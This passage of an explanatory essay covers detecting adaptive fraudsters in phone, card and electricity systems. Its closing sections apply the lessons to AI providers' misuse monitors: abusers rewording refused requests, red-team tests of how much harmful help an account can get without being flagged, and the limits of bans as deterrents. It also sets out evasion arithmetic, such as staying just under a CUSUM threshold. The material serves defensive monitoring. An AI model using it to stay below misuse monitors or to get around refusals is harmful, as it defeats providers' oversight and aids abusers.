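$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a customer averages five minutes of calls from the Bronx a night, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A night with three minutes scores 0, and a night with 15 minutes scores 5. The program then learns how much weight to give each measure and raises an alarm when the weighted total is high enough.

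Fawcett and Provost used four months of calls from the New York area. DC-1 found 3,630 rules in 879 accounts and kept 99 of the rules. It made two measures from each and selected 11 of these measures for the final detector. The test covered 5,000 account-days (one account's calls on one day), a fifth of which contained fraud. The researchers estimated that a false alarm cost $5 of an analyst's time. Missed fraud cost 40 cents a minute.

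| Detector | Average cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Alarm on every account-day | $20,000 |
| No alarms | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossible journeys | $17,578 |
| Sudden jumps in usage | $6,938 |
| Thirteen measures designed by hand | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | $5,403 |
| DC-1 plus the hand-designed measures | $5,078 |

One example of an impossible journey is a call from New York followed 20 minutes later by one from Los Angeles. Alarms for such journeys were usually right, but most fraud never triggered one. DC-1 did better than the hand-designed measures, which is a good argument for automatic rebuilding. But the training and test accounts came from the same four months, so these figures do not show how well a rebuilt detector keeps up with fraudsters who change tactics.

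The labels came from disputed bills. When a customer denied making some calls, the company and the customer agreed on a range of dates, and the company refunded the calls within it. Some of these calls were the customer's own, so Fawcett and Provost discarded refunded calls to numbers that the customer had also called at other times. They also waited two weeks for late reports before extracting the data. They found that DC-1 treated certain odd values, such as a cell site numbered 0, as strong signs of fraud. The refund process had written these values into the records, so a detector trained on them would have recognised refunded calls but been useless against new fraud.

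### How a card payment gets its label

Card issuers also learn from disputed bills, but they have a faster source of labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe the system their industrial partner uses every day.

When somebody pays by card, the system first checks things like the PIN, the balance and whether the card is blocked. For online payments, this takes a few milliseconds. Simple rules then stop clearly suspicious payments. These rules have to be very precise, because a mistake stops a genuine purchase. Every other payment goes through before the system compares it with the cardholder's history and computes a fraud score, using both the investigators' rules and a trained classifier. A high score comes too late to stop that payment, but it can prevent the next one.

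The highest-scoring payments become alerts. Investigators have time for only a few of these each day. When they contact a cardholder, they usually go through all the recent payments on the card, so one alert can produce several labels. If they confirm fraud, they block the card.

All other payments remain unlabelled for a while. Some cardholders later find a fraudulent payment on their statement and dispute it, which can lead to a chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses the payment and takes the money back from the merchant. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the system treats it as genuine. A fraud that both the system and the cardholder miss is therefore labelled as genuine in the training data.

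Label delay is the time between an event and reliable knowledge of whether it was abuse. For an online merchant, according to Tax and colleagues, an investigation takes minutes to days, while notice of fraud from outside can take days to weeks. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which limits how long the merchant has to wait. If the system blocks a payment automatically, the merchant may never reliably learn whether it was genuine. Companies can get around this by approving a random share of all payments, but then they knowingly let some fraud succeed.

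The company that worked with Dal Pozzolo and colleagues usually retrains its classifier once a day, when enough new labels have come in. Investigators can act sooner against a new kind of fraud by writing a rule to catch it until the classifier learns to recognise it.

### Combining fast and slow labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues objected to the obvious way to retrain, which is to train one classifier on all the labelled payments. They argued that the investigators' labels would have little influence on the classifier, because the delayed labels vastly outnumber them. Pooling would also mix the investigators' recent labels, which come only from cards the previous classifier flagged, with delayed labels that cover all cardholders but may be out of date.

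Their method trains one classifier, $F$, on the investigators' labels and another, $D$, on the delayed ones, then combines the two probabilities of fraud:

$$P(+ \mid x) = \alpha\,P_F(+ \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,P_D(+ \mid x).$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. With so many payments each day, only combined scores very close to 1 lead to an alert, so in practice both classifiers have to give the payment a very high score. Adjusting $\alpha$ from day to day hardly helped, even when the researchers picked the best value in hindsight.

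The data were more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. One set ran from September 2013 to January 2014 and the other from August 2014 to May 2015. The researchers removed the card number from the features so that the classifier could not recognise a card from an earlier fraud. In the main test, investigators could check 100 cards a day, and all other labels arrived after seven days. A detector's score was the share of checked cards that were fraudulent, so even a perfect detector would score only 50% on a day with 50 fraudulent cards.

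| Labels used for training | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and delayed labels, two classifiers | 35% | 37% |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 32% |
| Every label from the past week | 25% | 30% |
| Investigators' and delayed labels, one classifier | 22% | 25% |
| Delayed labels only | 21% | 25% |

Training two classifiers instead of one made the alerts about one and a half times as precise. The table also shows roughly how much label delay lowers performance. A classifier with every label from the past week, which no real issuer could have, scored four or five percentage points higher than one limited to labels at least a week old.

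More surprisingly, training on the investigators' labels alone worked better than training on a complete set from the past week. This may be partly because the investigators' labels covered 15 days instead of seven. They also concentrate on suspicious cards, where the classifier has to tell fraud from unusual but honest spending. The complete set was better for ranking all payments from most to least suspicious, but investigators see only the top of that ranking.

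Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving less weight to overrepresented kinds of cases. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the investigators' labels, the score fell from 32% to about 25%. The correction gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be checked, which were also the most likely to be fraudulent.

In a second test, with labels delayed by 15 days, the researchers never retrained one of the classifiers, which scored 20% on the earlier data and 23% on the later data. Daily retraining on delayed labels raised the score only to 24% in both periods, while the two-classifier method reached 38%. Retraining helped, but most of the gain came from the investigators' labels. The fraud in these data evidently changed too slowly to make an old classifier useless within a few months. The data also don't show how much of the change was a reaction to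 the detector.

### Fraudsters who return to old tactics

A classifier trained on the past few weeks gradually forgets older kinds of fraud. That is risky because, according to Tax and colleagues, fraudsters occasionally retry old tactics to see whether the system still catches them. Their paper gives no figures, but the behaviour is plausible because retrying a tactic takes little effort. In a simulation by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer similarly went back to words that the filter had stopped treating as suspicious.

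Rules can disappear in the same way. Investigators remove rules that produce too many false alerts. When nobody currently uses a tactic, the rule against it can produce only false alerts, so a rule that worked well as a deterrent looks useless.

One remedy is to keep the old examples of fraud and replace only the old examples of genuine payments. Fraud is rare, so this takes little storage. But honest customers' habits change too, and some may now shop in ways that only fraudsters did before, so the old fraud examples can cause false flags. An operator could limit these by regularly testing the old examples against current genuine payments.

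### Testing the game on card payments

None of this retraining uses a model of the fraudster, so whether one would help remains open. In 2017, master's students Frankie Zeager, Aksheetha Sridhar and Nathan Fogal tried adding one, using real card data. According to the University of Virginia School of Data Science, they started with a simple classifier and looked for the strategy that would get the most fraudulent payments past it. They then assumed the fraudster would use this strategy next and adapted the classifier to it.

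*Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018) reports that classifiers that anticipated the fraudster and were retrained did better than classifiers that did neither. Because the successful classifiers combined both methods, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from anticipating the fraudster. The fraudster was also simulated, so the result depends on whether real fraudsters would choose the same strategy.

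Mead and colleagues, at the same university, extended this work with a simulated fraudster who learns by trial and error. They had nearly 86 million payments from a major financial institution, about 0.1% of them fraudulent, and trained a very simple detector on samples of them. It considered only the number of earlier small and large payments on the card, and whether the next one was small or large.

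The fraudster spent $50 on each stolen card and then chose between small payments worth $5 and large ones worth $50. The card stopped working after the first refusal or after five payments. For each situation $s$ and choice $a$, the fraudster kept a running average $Q(s,a)$ of the money that followed. After the $N$th try, which brought in $G$, the average became

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{N}\big(G - Q(s,a)\big).$$

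The fraudster learned from 200 cards in each of ten trials, while the researchers randomly changed the detector's threshold at regular intervals. They measured the fraudster's profit as a share of the possible profit, counting both from the worst result, a loss of $50. For example, a fraudster who made $50 out of a possible $125 captured (50 + 50) / (125 + 50) = 57%.

When the threshold never changed, the fraudster soon found the best sequence of payments and stuck to it. Changing the threshold every 64 cards reduced the captured share, and changing it every 32 or 16 cards reduced it further. More frequent changes made little additional difference.

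The random thresholds contained no new information about fraud, so some of the benefit of retraining may come from making the fraudster's knowledge out of date. But the detector in this experiment was only modestly better than guessing, and real thieves can also vary the shop, the place and the exact amount. Mead and colleagues acknowledged that real thieves may also learn faster than the simulated fraudster. However, Lunghi (2025) found that standard attacks from machine-learning research work poorly on card fraud detectors, partly because thieves know little about the cards they steal. *FRAUD-RLA*, an attack Lunghi designed around these limits, did better.

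Another way to anticipate fraudsters is to add simulated attacks to the training data. A fraudster can change the details of a payment, but has no direct access to the features the issuer computes from them. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) therefore calculates, during training, how each change in the details would affect the features. On real card data, this prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks, but lowered performance by less than 7% when there were no attacks. If these two figures are comparable, the training is worthwhile when the detector is under such attacks more than about a fifth of the time.

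### A test with real attacks

The best evidence for modelling the fraudster comes from *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (2026) by Tan, Zhao and colleagues, who worked with one of the world's largest online payment companies. Their system, GAMER, randomly ignores some features of a payment. A fraudster who has paid to fake a feature wastes the money if GAMER ignores it.

Let $C_i$ be the cost of faking feature $i$ and $\Delta U_i$ the gain from faking it when the detector uses it. If the detector uses the feature with probability $p_i$, faking it brings an expected profit of $p_i\,\Delta U_i - C_i$. This profit is zero or less when the detector chooses

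$$p_i = \min\left(1, \frac{C_i}{\Delta U_i}\right).$$

If a feature costs more to fake than the fraudster could gain, the detector always uses it. Fraudsters can fake an account's age by buying an older account. Tan and colleagues found that six-month-old accounts sold for about $42 and new ones for about $21, so the extra age cost about $21. If that age were worth $30 to the fraudster, a figure invented for illustration, the detector would use account age 70% of the time.

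Ignoring features also throws away useful information about honest customers. GAMER therefore runs two models, one with all the features and one trained with some of them randomly hidden. When their scores differ by an unusual amount, GAMER treats part of the payment data as faked and relies on the second model. If the first model detects fraud, however, GAMER always uses that result, because a fraudster would not fake a feature to get caught.

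Tan and colleagues trained the models on payments from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on payments from 28 November to 28 January 2023. They used customers' complaints as labels. The test data included real attempts at evasion. In January, fraudsters found weaknesses in the company's existing detector and altered their transactions to exploit them, which doubled the company's loss rate that month.

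The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fraud caught. GAMER raised it from 0.53 to 0.67 with one type of model and from 0.55 to 0.68 with another, an improvement of about 24%. The paper's headline figure of 67.5% comes from a daily comparison between GAMER and its own all-features model.

GAMER also needs estimates of fraudsters' costs, which the company's security experts provided. These estimates do not have to be very accurate. In simulations on a public dataset, errors of up to 300% lowered the average F1 score by only 6.5%.

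The fraudsters in the January data were reacting to the company's old detector, so the test could not show how they would respond to GAMER. Its later use gives some indication. Tan and colleagues estimate that GAMER raised fraudsters' costs by about 20%, and daily attacks fell by 10–20%, although attackers moved to other payment platforms.

Still, the study does not show that modelling the fraudster is better than retraining. Every model in the test had learned from data that ended in November. A card issuer that retrained daily would have started learning from the January attacks as soon as the first complaints arrived. GAMER's advantage is greatest before those complaints come in, and a company could retrain GAMER too.

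### When retraining is enough

Retraining can only work if somebody eventually discovers the fraud. Cardholders have reason to check their statements because their own money is at stake. Where victims have no such record to check, missed abuse may stay in the training data labelled as innocent, and retraining on it can teach the detector to repeat the mistake.

The labels must also arrive while fraudsters are still using the tactic. Suppose they use it evenly over $T$ days, and the operator needs $d$ days to collect labels and retrain. Even if the new detector is perfect, it can stop at most

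$$1 - \frac{d}{T}$$

of that fraud. With a delay of seven days, this is 77% for a tactic that lasts 30 days, 30% for one that lasts ten, and nothing for one that lasts five. Fraudsters who abandon a tactic as soon as it stops working do not reduce this share, since by then the detector has already caught up. Those who switch on a schedule, before the labels arrive, can stay ahead indefinitely.

Investigators can shorten the delay to about a day, but only for payments that trigger an alert. When the current detector doesn't flag a new tactic, the operator has to wait for the slow labels. The fast labels are therefore least useful against the fraud that differs most from what the operator already knows.

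Finally, the next attack has to resemble the confirmed ones. Tax and colleagues report that classifiers trained on labelled fraud often do better in practice than methods that look only for unusual behaviour, especially against attacks that were already under way during training. Card fraud often meets this condition, because thieves tend to repeat what works. Retraining against card fraud therefore depends much less on game theory than it would if attackers planned each attack afresh.

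### Retraining after a case of AI misuse

AI providers respond to attackers in a similar way when they disrupt a misuse campaign, study how it worked and strengthen their safeguards against the same methods. A provider that keeps the conversations can learn more about an abuser's methods than a card issuer can from a fraudulent payment, which reveals an amount and a shop but little about the plan behind it. The provider can see what the abuser asked for, which requests the model refused and how the abuser reworded them.

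But a provider may have only a handful of confirmed cases of a particular kind. DC-1 had hundreds of accounts to compare, so it could drop rules that fitted only one. A classifier trained on one hacking campaign may learn to recognise the group's language or favourite software instead of the abuse itself. Testers could write variations on the case to make the training data more general, but they would be predicting the attacker's next move, as on the first view.

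Labels are a bigger problem. A company that loses control of its API key may notice charges for requests it never made, much as phone customers noticed calls from cloned phones. But when abusers use their own accounts, there is no wronged customer to dispute the bill, and the victims of a scam or a break-in seldom know which AI model the attacker used, if any. Most of the provider's confirmed cases will then be ones its own monitor or investigators found, and retraining the monitor on them will mainly make it better at finding similar cases.

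## Third view: deter through inspection and penalties, as electricity companies do

Electricity companies have to look for theft themselves, because customers don't complain when their bills are too low. An AI provider is in much the same position when abusers use their own accounts. On the third view, electricity companies can keep theft down without catching every thief, by making the expected fine larger than the saving.

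### A thief with a fixed address

A household that tampers with its electricity meter has a contract and an address, so it would have to move house to get a fresh start, whereas a card thief can switch to another card when one stops working. The household also has to cheat for months to save much money, which gives the company many chances to notice. In Spain, a meter stays in place for 15 years, according to *Using Smart Meter Tamper Detection Event and Algorithm to Predict Possible Frauds* (2024), a case study from E.DSO, an association of European grid companies.

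According to the case study, the Spanish grid company i-DE uses meter records to decide which homes to inspect. Its meters record the time whenever somebody opens the cover, even if the meter is switched off. i-DE collects these records every day and orders an inspection if consumption fell by at least 25% in the week after the opening, unless its own maintenance work could explain the opening. In 2024, about 35% of 626 inspections found fraud or a poor connection, and i-DE recovered 802 megawatt-hours of unbilled electricity, or about 3.7 megawatt-hours for each successful visit.

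Around 2013, when the system was new, i-DE ordered many inspections. E.DSO says the number later fell because dishonest customers now know about the detector and most of them are deterred. But i-DE may already have caught the people who used to open their meters, or thieves may have switched to methods that leave the cover closed, such as tapping the power line before it reaches the meter. *F-DETA*, by Badrinath Krishna, Lee and colleagues, also cites security tests in which the tamper protection on a variety of meters proved ineffective. The decline is decent evidence that customers stopped opening their meters, but weaker evidence that they stopped stealing.

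### What the customer weighs up

Amin, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Electricity Theft Detection in Smart Utility Networks*, treat theft as a Stackelberg game in which the electricity company leads and its customers follow. The company chooses a price per unit, a level of spending on monitoring and a schedule of fines. More spending raises the chance of detection. Customers know all this before they act, and dishonest ones weigh what they would save by stealing against the fine and the chance of having to pay it.

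Amin, Schwartz and Tembine, in *Incentives and Security in Electricity Distribution Networks*, had earlier worked out the customer's decision in detail, for a case where a regulator sets the fines. Let $q_B$ be the electricity a customer pays for and $q_U$ the electricity the customer steals. The customer chooses both amounts to maximise

$$\theta\, u(q_B + q_U) - T(q_B) - \rho(e)\, F(q_U).$$

The first term is the value of the electricity to the customer, with $\theta$ higher for customers who need more of it. $T$ is the bill, $F$ the fine, and $\rho(e)$ the chance of detection when the company puts effort $e$ into monitoring. A customer who both buys and steals will choose amounts for which

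$$T'(q_B) = \rho(e)\, F'(q_U).$$

The customer steals until the expected fine for one more unit equals the price of buying it. If a kilowatt-hour costs 20 cents and the chance of detection is 5%, the customer stops when another stolen kilowatt-hour would add €4 to the fine. If the chance of detection doubles, the customer stops at €2, which means less theft when fines rise steeply with the amount stolen. Theft ends completely only if the expected fine for the first kilowatt-hour is higher than the price.

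The price matters as well as the fine, because expensive electricity is more tempting to steal. *Energy Theft in Brazil*, a study of a major utility's customers before and after a permanent price increase, found that the possibility of theft raised the price elasticity of demand from 0.24 to 0.39. A 10% price rise would therefore reduce paid consumption by about 3.9% instead of 2.4%, as some customers switch to stealing. A company that ignores theft when setting its price will overestimate its revenue.

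The expected fine also depends on whether anyone collects it. *Policy considerations for limiting electricity theft in the developing countries* (Jamil and Ahmad, 2019) adds corrupt employees to the model. These employees take private payments from customers and risk dismissal. A customer who can bribe the inspector faces a much lower penalty than the official one, however good the detector is. The paper's remedies include paying employees enough that they would not want to lose their jobs.

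### Why thieves may steal less without stopping

Suppose a household steals electricity worth €40 a month and the fine is €600. All the figures here are invented.

| Monthly theft | Monthly chance of detection | Expected fine | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 5% | €30 | €10 |
| €40 | 8% | €48 | −€8 |
| €20 | 2% | €12 | €8 |

A thief who steals €40 of electricity a month and has a 5% chance of being detected each month is caught after 20 months on average. By then the thief has taken €800, which is more than the fine, so the theft is profitable. When the company improves its detector and raises the chance to 8%, the average thief is caught after 12.5 months and has taken €500. That is less than the fine, so stealing €40 a month is no longer worthwhile.

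But the thief can instead steal €20 a month, which is harder to tell from ordinary thrift and which the better detector catches only 2% of the time. The expected gain is €8, almost as much as before. The household still steals, though the company loses half as much to it.

To stop the smaller theft as well, the company would need to raise its chance of detection above 3.3% or the fine above €1,000. Detecting more thefts of this size would probably mean flagging more honest households, because many of them also have months of low consumption. Announcing a higher fine costs the company nothing, but the fine would do more harm to anyone wrongly accused, and some households could not pay it.

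The penalty has to be larger than the unpaid bill. If the company only recovers the value of what the household stole, then leaving aside the embarrassment of being caught, theft is profitable even with a 90% chance of detection, because a thief who is caught only pays late for electricity that would otherwise have been free.

### How much detection is worth buying

The analysis in *RC+EI for Electricity CPS* (Amin, Schwartz and Teneketzis, 2014) implies that customers steal less when fines are higher or detection is more likely, and that the company spends more on monitoring when monitoring is cheaper or customers steal more. A profit-maximising company will stop increasing its spending once another euro of monitoring saves less than a euro, which can happen long before theft reaches zero.

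Like the card-fraud rules that investigators remove, inspections can look useless because they deter the theft they would otherwise find. A company that cuts its inspections for this reason encourages theft again. *Network interdiction and inspection models for cyber-physical security* (Amin, 2017) studies this kind of conflict as an inspection game. The company doesn't know which customers are dishonest or whether the average level of theft is high or low. It has to weigh the gains from investigation and deterrence against the cost of inspections and false alarms.

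A simple version of such a game uses the €40 theft and the €600 fine from above. Suppose an inspection costs €60 and always finds theft. Inspecting a random household is worthwhile if more than 10% of households steal, since the expected fine then exceeds €60. Stealing is worthwhile if the company inspects fewer than one household in 15 each month. In equilibrium, 10% of households steal and the company inspects one in 15. The thefts cost the company an average of €4 per household per month, and the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspections.

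Alternatively, the company could commit to inspecting slightly more than one household in 15, whatever happens. Theft would stop, there would be no fines, and the inspections would cost just over €4 per household. The company would be no better off than before, so it has little financial reason to eliminate theft, even though its customers and the public might strongly prefer that.

Regulation can weaken the incentive further. In many countries a regulator caps the average revenue a company may earn per unit of electricity. In their earlier paper, Amin and colleagues compared two ways of applying the cap. The company can collect more from paying customers to make up for theft if stolen units count towards the total, but not if only billed and recovered units count. They found that counting stolen units can lead to higher profits and lower investment in monitoring, and they recommended that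 regulators set explicit targets for losses. The 2015 model compares an unregulated monopoly with perfect competition and also supports regulation that encourages investment in monitoring.

These results may help explain why theft persists in some places. Amin and colleagues put losses from theft and other unpaid use at 20–30% a year in developing countries, whereas theft in the United States gets little attention. They also note that when state-owned companies were reformed successfully, monitoring tended to become stronger and losses tended to fall dramatically. But such reforms usually change several things at once, including ownership and billing, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to monitoring.

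### Ranking detectors by what a clever thief could take

In the worked example, what mattered after the detector improved was how much a thief could still take at little risk. The usual tests measure how many known thieves a detector catches and how many honest customers it flags, but not this amount. Mashima and Cárdenas (2012), in *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks*, proposed comparing detectors by the cost of the worst theft each would miss.

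The comparison starts by setting the detectors' thresholds so that they produce the same rate of false flags. For each detector $D$, the researchers then look for the false readings that would steal the most electricity without an alarm:

$$L(D) = \max_{y\,:\,D(y)\,=\,\text{no alarm}} \; \sum_t (x_t - y_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the household's true consumption at time $t$ and $y_t$ the reading it reports. The best detector is the one with the smallest $L(D)$.

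According to Ji and Rivera's presentation of the paper, also titled *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks*, Mashima and Cárdenas used six months of real readings, taken every 15 minutes, from 108 residential and commercial customers. They compared five detectors. The simplest raises an alarm if a day's average consumption is lower than on any day in the recent training data. A thief can evade it by reporting exactly the lowest daily average in that data all day. Of the other four, EWMA gives more weight to recent readings, CUSUM adds up small shortfalls, LOF compares the pattern of a whole day with earlier days, and ARMA-GLR uses a statistical forecast of the customer's consumption.

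CUSUM is a good example of how a thief can calculate the limit. After each reading $Y_i$, it updates a running total,

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + \mu - Y_i - b),$$

where $\mu$ is the customer's expected reading and $b$ an allowance for normal variation. An alarm follows if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Over $N$ readings, a thief can lower each one by $b + \tau/N$ and reach the threshold without crossing it. Suppose a household uses 24 kWh a day, in 96 readings of 0.25 kWh, with an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 1.2. The thief can lower each reading by 0.0625 kWh and steal 6 kWh, a quarter of the day's use. Most of this comes from the allowance, so tightening the threshold alone would hardly help.

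In *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS*, Cárdenas and Daescu reprint the results as curves, one for each detector. The curves plot the average loss per attack, on a scale of 5 to 20 kWh, against the false-alarm rate. A company can use them to choose the detector with the lowest loss at the false-alarm rate the company can tolerate.

This ranking can differ sharply from one based on past theft. For example, suppose two detectors flag the same number of honest households, all of which use 20 kWh a day. Detector A flags any meter that reads zero for an hour or more, and detector B flags any day below 15 kWh. Of 100 known thieves, 90 made their meters read zero for two hours every evening, hiding 4 kWh, and the other ten halved every reading. A catches the first 90 and B only the other ten. But a thief who knows about A can steal nearly 20 kWh a day undetected by reporting a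 little use all day, whereas one who knows about B can steal no more than 5.

Cárdenas and Daescu trace the problem to industrial safety, where engineers first designed such detectors to notice random faults. Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker tries to stay below the threshold. The same measure can help choose the threshold. In a simulated chemical reactor, a threshold below 1.8 on the detector's own scale kept undetected attacks from raising the pressure to an unsafe level, though it could not prevent the attacks.

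The worst undetected loss is still an upper limit that few thieves are likely to reach, because few know the detector and its threshold exactly. Ji and Rivera note that all these methods do much better against thieves who lack this knowledge. A company that chose its detector only by the worst undetected loss might catch fewer of the clumsy thieves it has, as with detector B and the corrected spam filter.

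The calculation can also miss methods that nobody has thought of. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues identified seven classes of attack, only two of which they had found in earlier work. They measured the thief's profit in money,

$$\alpha = \sum_t \lambda(t)\,\big[D(t) - D'(t)\big]\,\Delta t,$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the price at time $t$, $D(t)$ the true demand, $D'(t)$ the reported demand and $\Delta t$ the time between readings. With this formula, a thief can profit without hiding any consumption in total. If electricity costs 30 cents in the evening and 10 cents at night, reporting 10 kWh of evening use as night-time use saves €2, and a detector that checks only daily totals won't notice.

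Companies can also install a meter for a whole neighbourhood and compare its reading with the sum of the household meters. A thief can defeat this check by making a neighbour's meter read too high, so that the neighbour pays and the company loses nothing. To catch such attacks, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues built a detector that compares the distribution of a customer's readings with the usual one. In tests with false readings added to real Irish data, it reduced theft by up to 94.8% more than the most advanced earlier detector they knew of.

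Thieves can also exploit retraining by lowering their readings slowly enough that a detector trained on recent readings comes to accept them as normal. Mashima and Cárdenas also included this kind of contamination in their study. A household has years to do this, whereas a card thief seldom controls a card long enough to change what the bank considers normal.

### Most tests still use old theft

More than a decade later, researchers still often test detectors against a fixed set of past thefts. Radeef, Yussof and colleagues (2026), in *CTGAN–ENN Resampling for Imbalanced Electricity Theft Detection*, used data from January 2014 to September 2016 on 42,372 Chinese customers, 8.5% of whom were labelled as thieves. They trained five kinds of classifier on some of the customers and tested them on others from the same period. Their preferred classifier caught 69% of the labelled thieves, and about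 45% of its flags were correct.

There were too few thieves to train the classifier, so the researchers generated artificial ones with a model trained on the real ones. This gives the classifier more examples of the old kinds of theft, but none of how a thief would respond to the new classifier. Their table of earlier work suggests that this gap is common. Nine of the 11 studies it lists, published between 2020 and 2026, used the same Chinese dataset. In the table, the researchers criticise the studies for problems such as heavy computation and poor handling of rare cases, but never for assuming that thieves don't adapt.

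Some researchers do test against thieves who adapt. *Evaluating Detectors on Optimal Attack Vectors That Enable Electricity Theft and DER Fraud (2018)* extends the approach to customers who sell solar or wind power and could overstate how much they produced. Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin, in *Detection of Electricity Theft False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, object that researchers have usually tested detectors against only one type of attack, whereas real customers may use several. Fixed tests remain popular partly because everyone can use the same public data and compare scores, while a test against the thief's best reply needs a new attack for every detector.

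### Deterring misuse of an AI service

The case for deterrence on AI services starts from the provider's records. A dishonest household can falsify its meter readings, but an abuser has to send the actual request to get an answer. The provider can keep these requests for a while and search them again when it learns of a new tactic, so it can catch abuse that the monitor missed at first. Repeated abuse also raises the risk of getting caught. If each abusive session has an independent 2% chance of detection, someone who runs 100 sessions has an 87% chance of getting caught at least once.

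A provider that relies on deterrence has to make sustained abuse likely to end in a loss that the abuser cares about. It does not have to predict every disguise or wait for enough confirmed cases to retrain on. Many customers have something to lose. A software company whose product depends on a model could lose its business along with its account, and an employee who misuses an employer's account could lose their job. Even a mediocre monitor may be enough to deter such users, provided they know it exists.

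The worst-undetected-loss measure would be useful here too. A provider could ask its testers to get as much harmful help as possible from one account without being flagged, then choose the monitor that lets them get the least. *A game theory model for electricity theft detection and privacy-aware control in AMI systems* (Cardenas, Amin and colleagues, 2012) describes a thief who wants to steal a fixed amount with the smallest possible chance of detection. This thief may be closer to someone who needs a certain number of answers to finish an attack and has no use for more. The provider would then measure the chance of finishing undetected. In either test, the provider would have to decide how to add up harmful answers, which differ from one another far more than kilowatt-hours do.

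The first difficulty is that a provider can usually close an account but cannot fine its owner. Suppose misuse is worth €40 a month and a replacement account costs €20, a price that identity checks might raise. If the provider bans the abuser every month, but only after that month's work is done, the abuser still makes €20 a month. Better detection can reduce this profit by stopping the work sooner, but a ban does not expose the abuser to a loss many times larger than the gain, as a €600 fine does. A provider can sue or go to the police, but only if it can find out who the abuser is and a court can reach them.

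An API provider could imitate a fine by taking a deposit from new customers and keeping it after a ban. That would put off some honest customers and penalise those the monitor flags by mistake. It also would not deter thieves who use stolen API keys, because the key's owner would lose the deposit and the thief would lose only the use of the key.

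## Fourth view: a fixed attacker is a good enough model for most abuse

The first three views are concerned with abusers who respond to the detector. The fourth is that such abusers are too rare to justify the extra work. Most abusers, on this view, have little skill, reuse other people's tools and tricks, and go elsewhere when blocked, so a detector trained on past cases will catch most future ones.

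Some of the card-fraud evidence fits this view. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues left one classifier untouched for months and retrained another every day on delayed labels, and the untouched one's alerts were almost as precise. Facebook (2015) summarised a spam event on its engineering blog, where one speaker said that attackers abandon unprofitable campaigns. Facebook had raised their costs by making developer accounts scarce and asking for more verification. This also fits the view, since a spammer who gives up is no harder to deal with than one who never changes.

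### What attackers do to working detectors

Research on evasion often assumes a skilled attacker. A typical attack in this research computes the model's gradients, which show how each small change to a case would affect its score, and then makes the most effective changes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use much simpler methods. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About 63% used images, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions.

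Researchers examined a commercial detector that uses screenshots of web pages to find phishing sites, which imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers had to review 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The other 4,500 merely looked unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Natural drift therefore accounted for about 45 times as many of the reviewed pages as possible evasion did.

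The 100 evasive pages used simple tricks. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 of them, used a blurry logo on 23, and left the name out on 16. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

These phishers disguise their pages, but a detector can learn a disguise from old examples if it stays the same for years. Disguise is therefore compatible with the fourth view, as long as abusers' behaviour is stable. The study is better evidence against the first view's perfectly informed attacker than for a fixed one. It also covers only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the researchers would not have seen any page that it confidently misclassified as innocent. In a 2023 poster, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

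Skilled people can beat such detectors. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page. One contestant working alone took 12 days, and the winning pair finished on the last of the 42 days. Few phishers would spend that long, because blurring a logo often works.

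Deployed systems also make careful optimisation difficult. Facebook's spam defence first checks whether a script is responsible for an action, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether it behaves unlike ordinary accounts. Only the last layer classifies the content, the part most research attacks target. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders cannot see the gradients of network intrusion detectors or easily query them, so most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

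### The price of preparing for a better attacker

A detector that resists evasion usually makes more mistakes on ordinary cases, because it has to ignore clues that are informative but easy to fake. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) warns that this loss of accuracy may be unjustifiable where nobody is trying to evade the detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) calculates how large a loss is acceptable.

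Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary detector and $z$ the accuracy that the resistant one gives up. Let $p$ be the share of all cases that an attacker has designed to fool the detector, and suppose an error on one of these costs $k$ times as much as any other error. The ordinary detector gets all of the designed cases wrong, while the resistant one treats them like any others. The two are equally costly when

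$$(1-p)(1-A) + kp = (1-p)(1-A+z) + kp(1-A+z),$$

which gives

$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

If all errors are equally bad, this is $pA$. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary detector is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, so the resistant detector must be at least 94.05% accurate.

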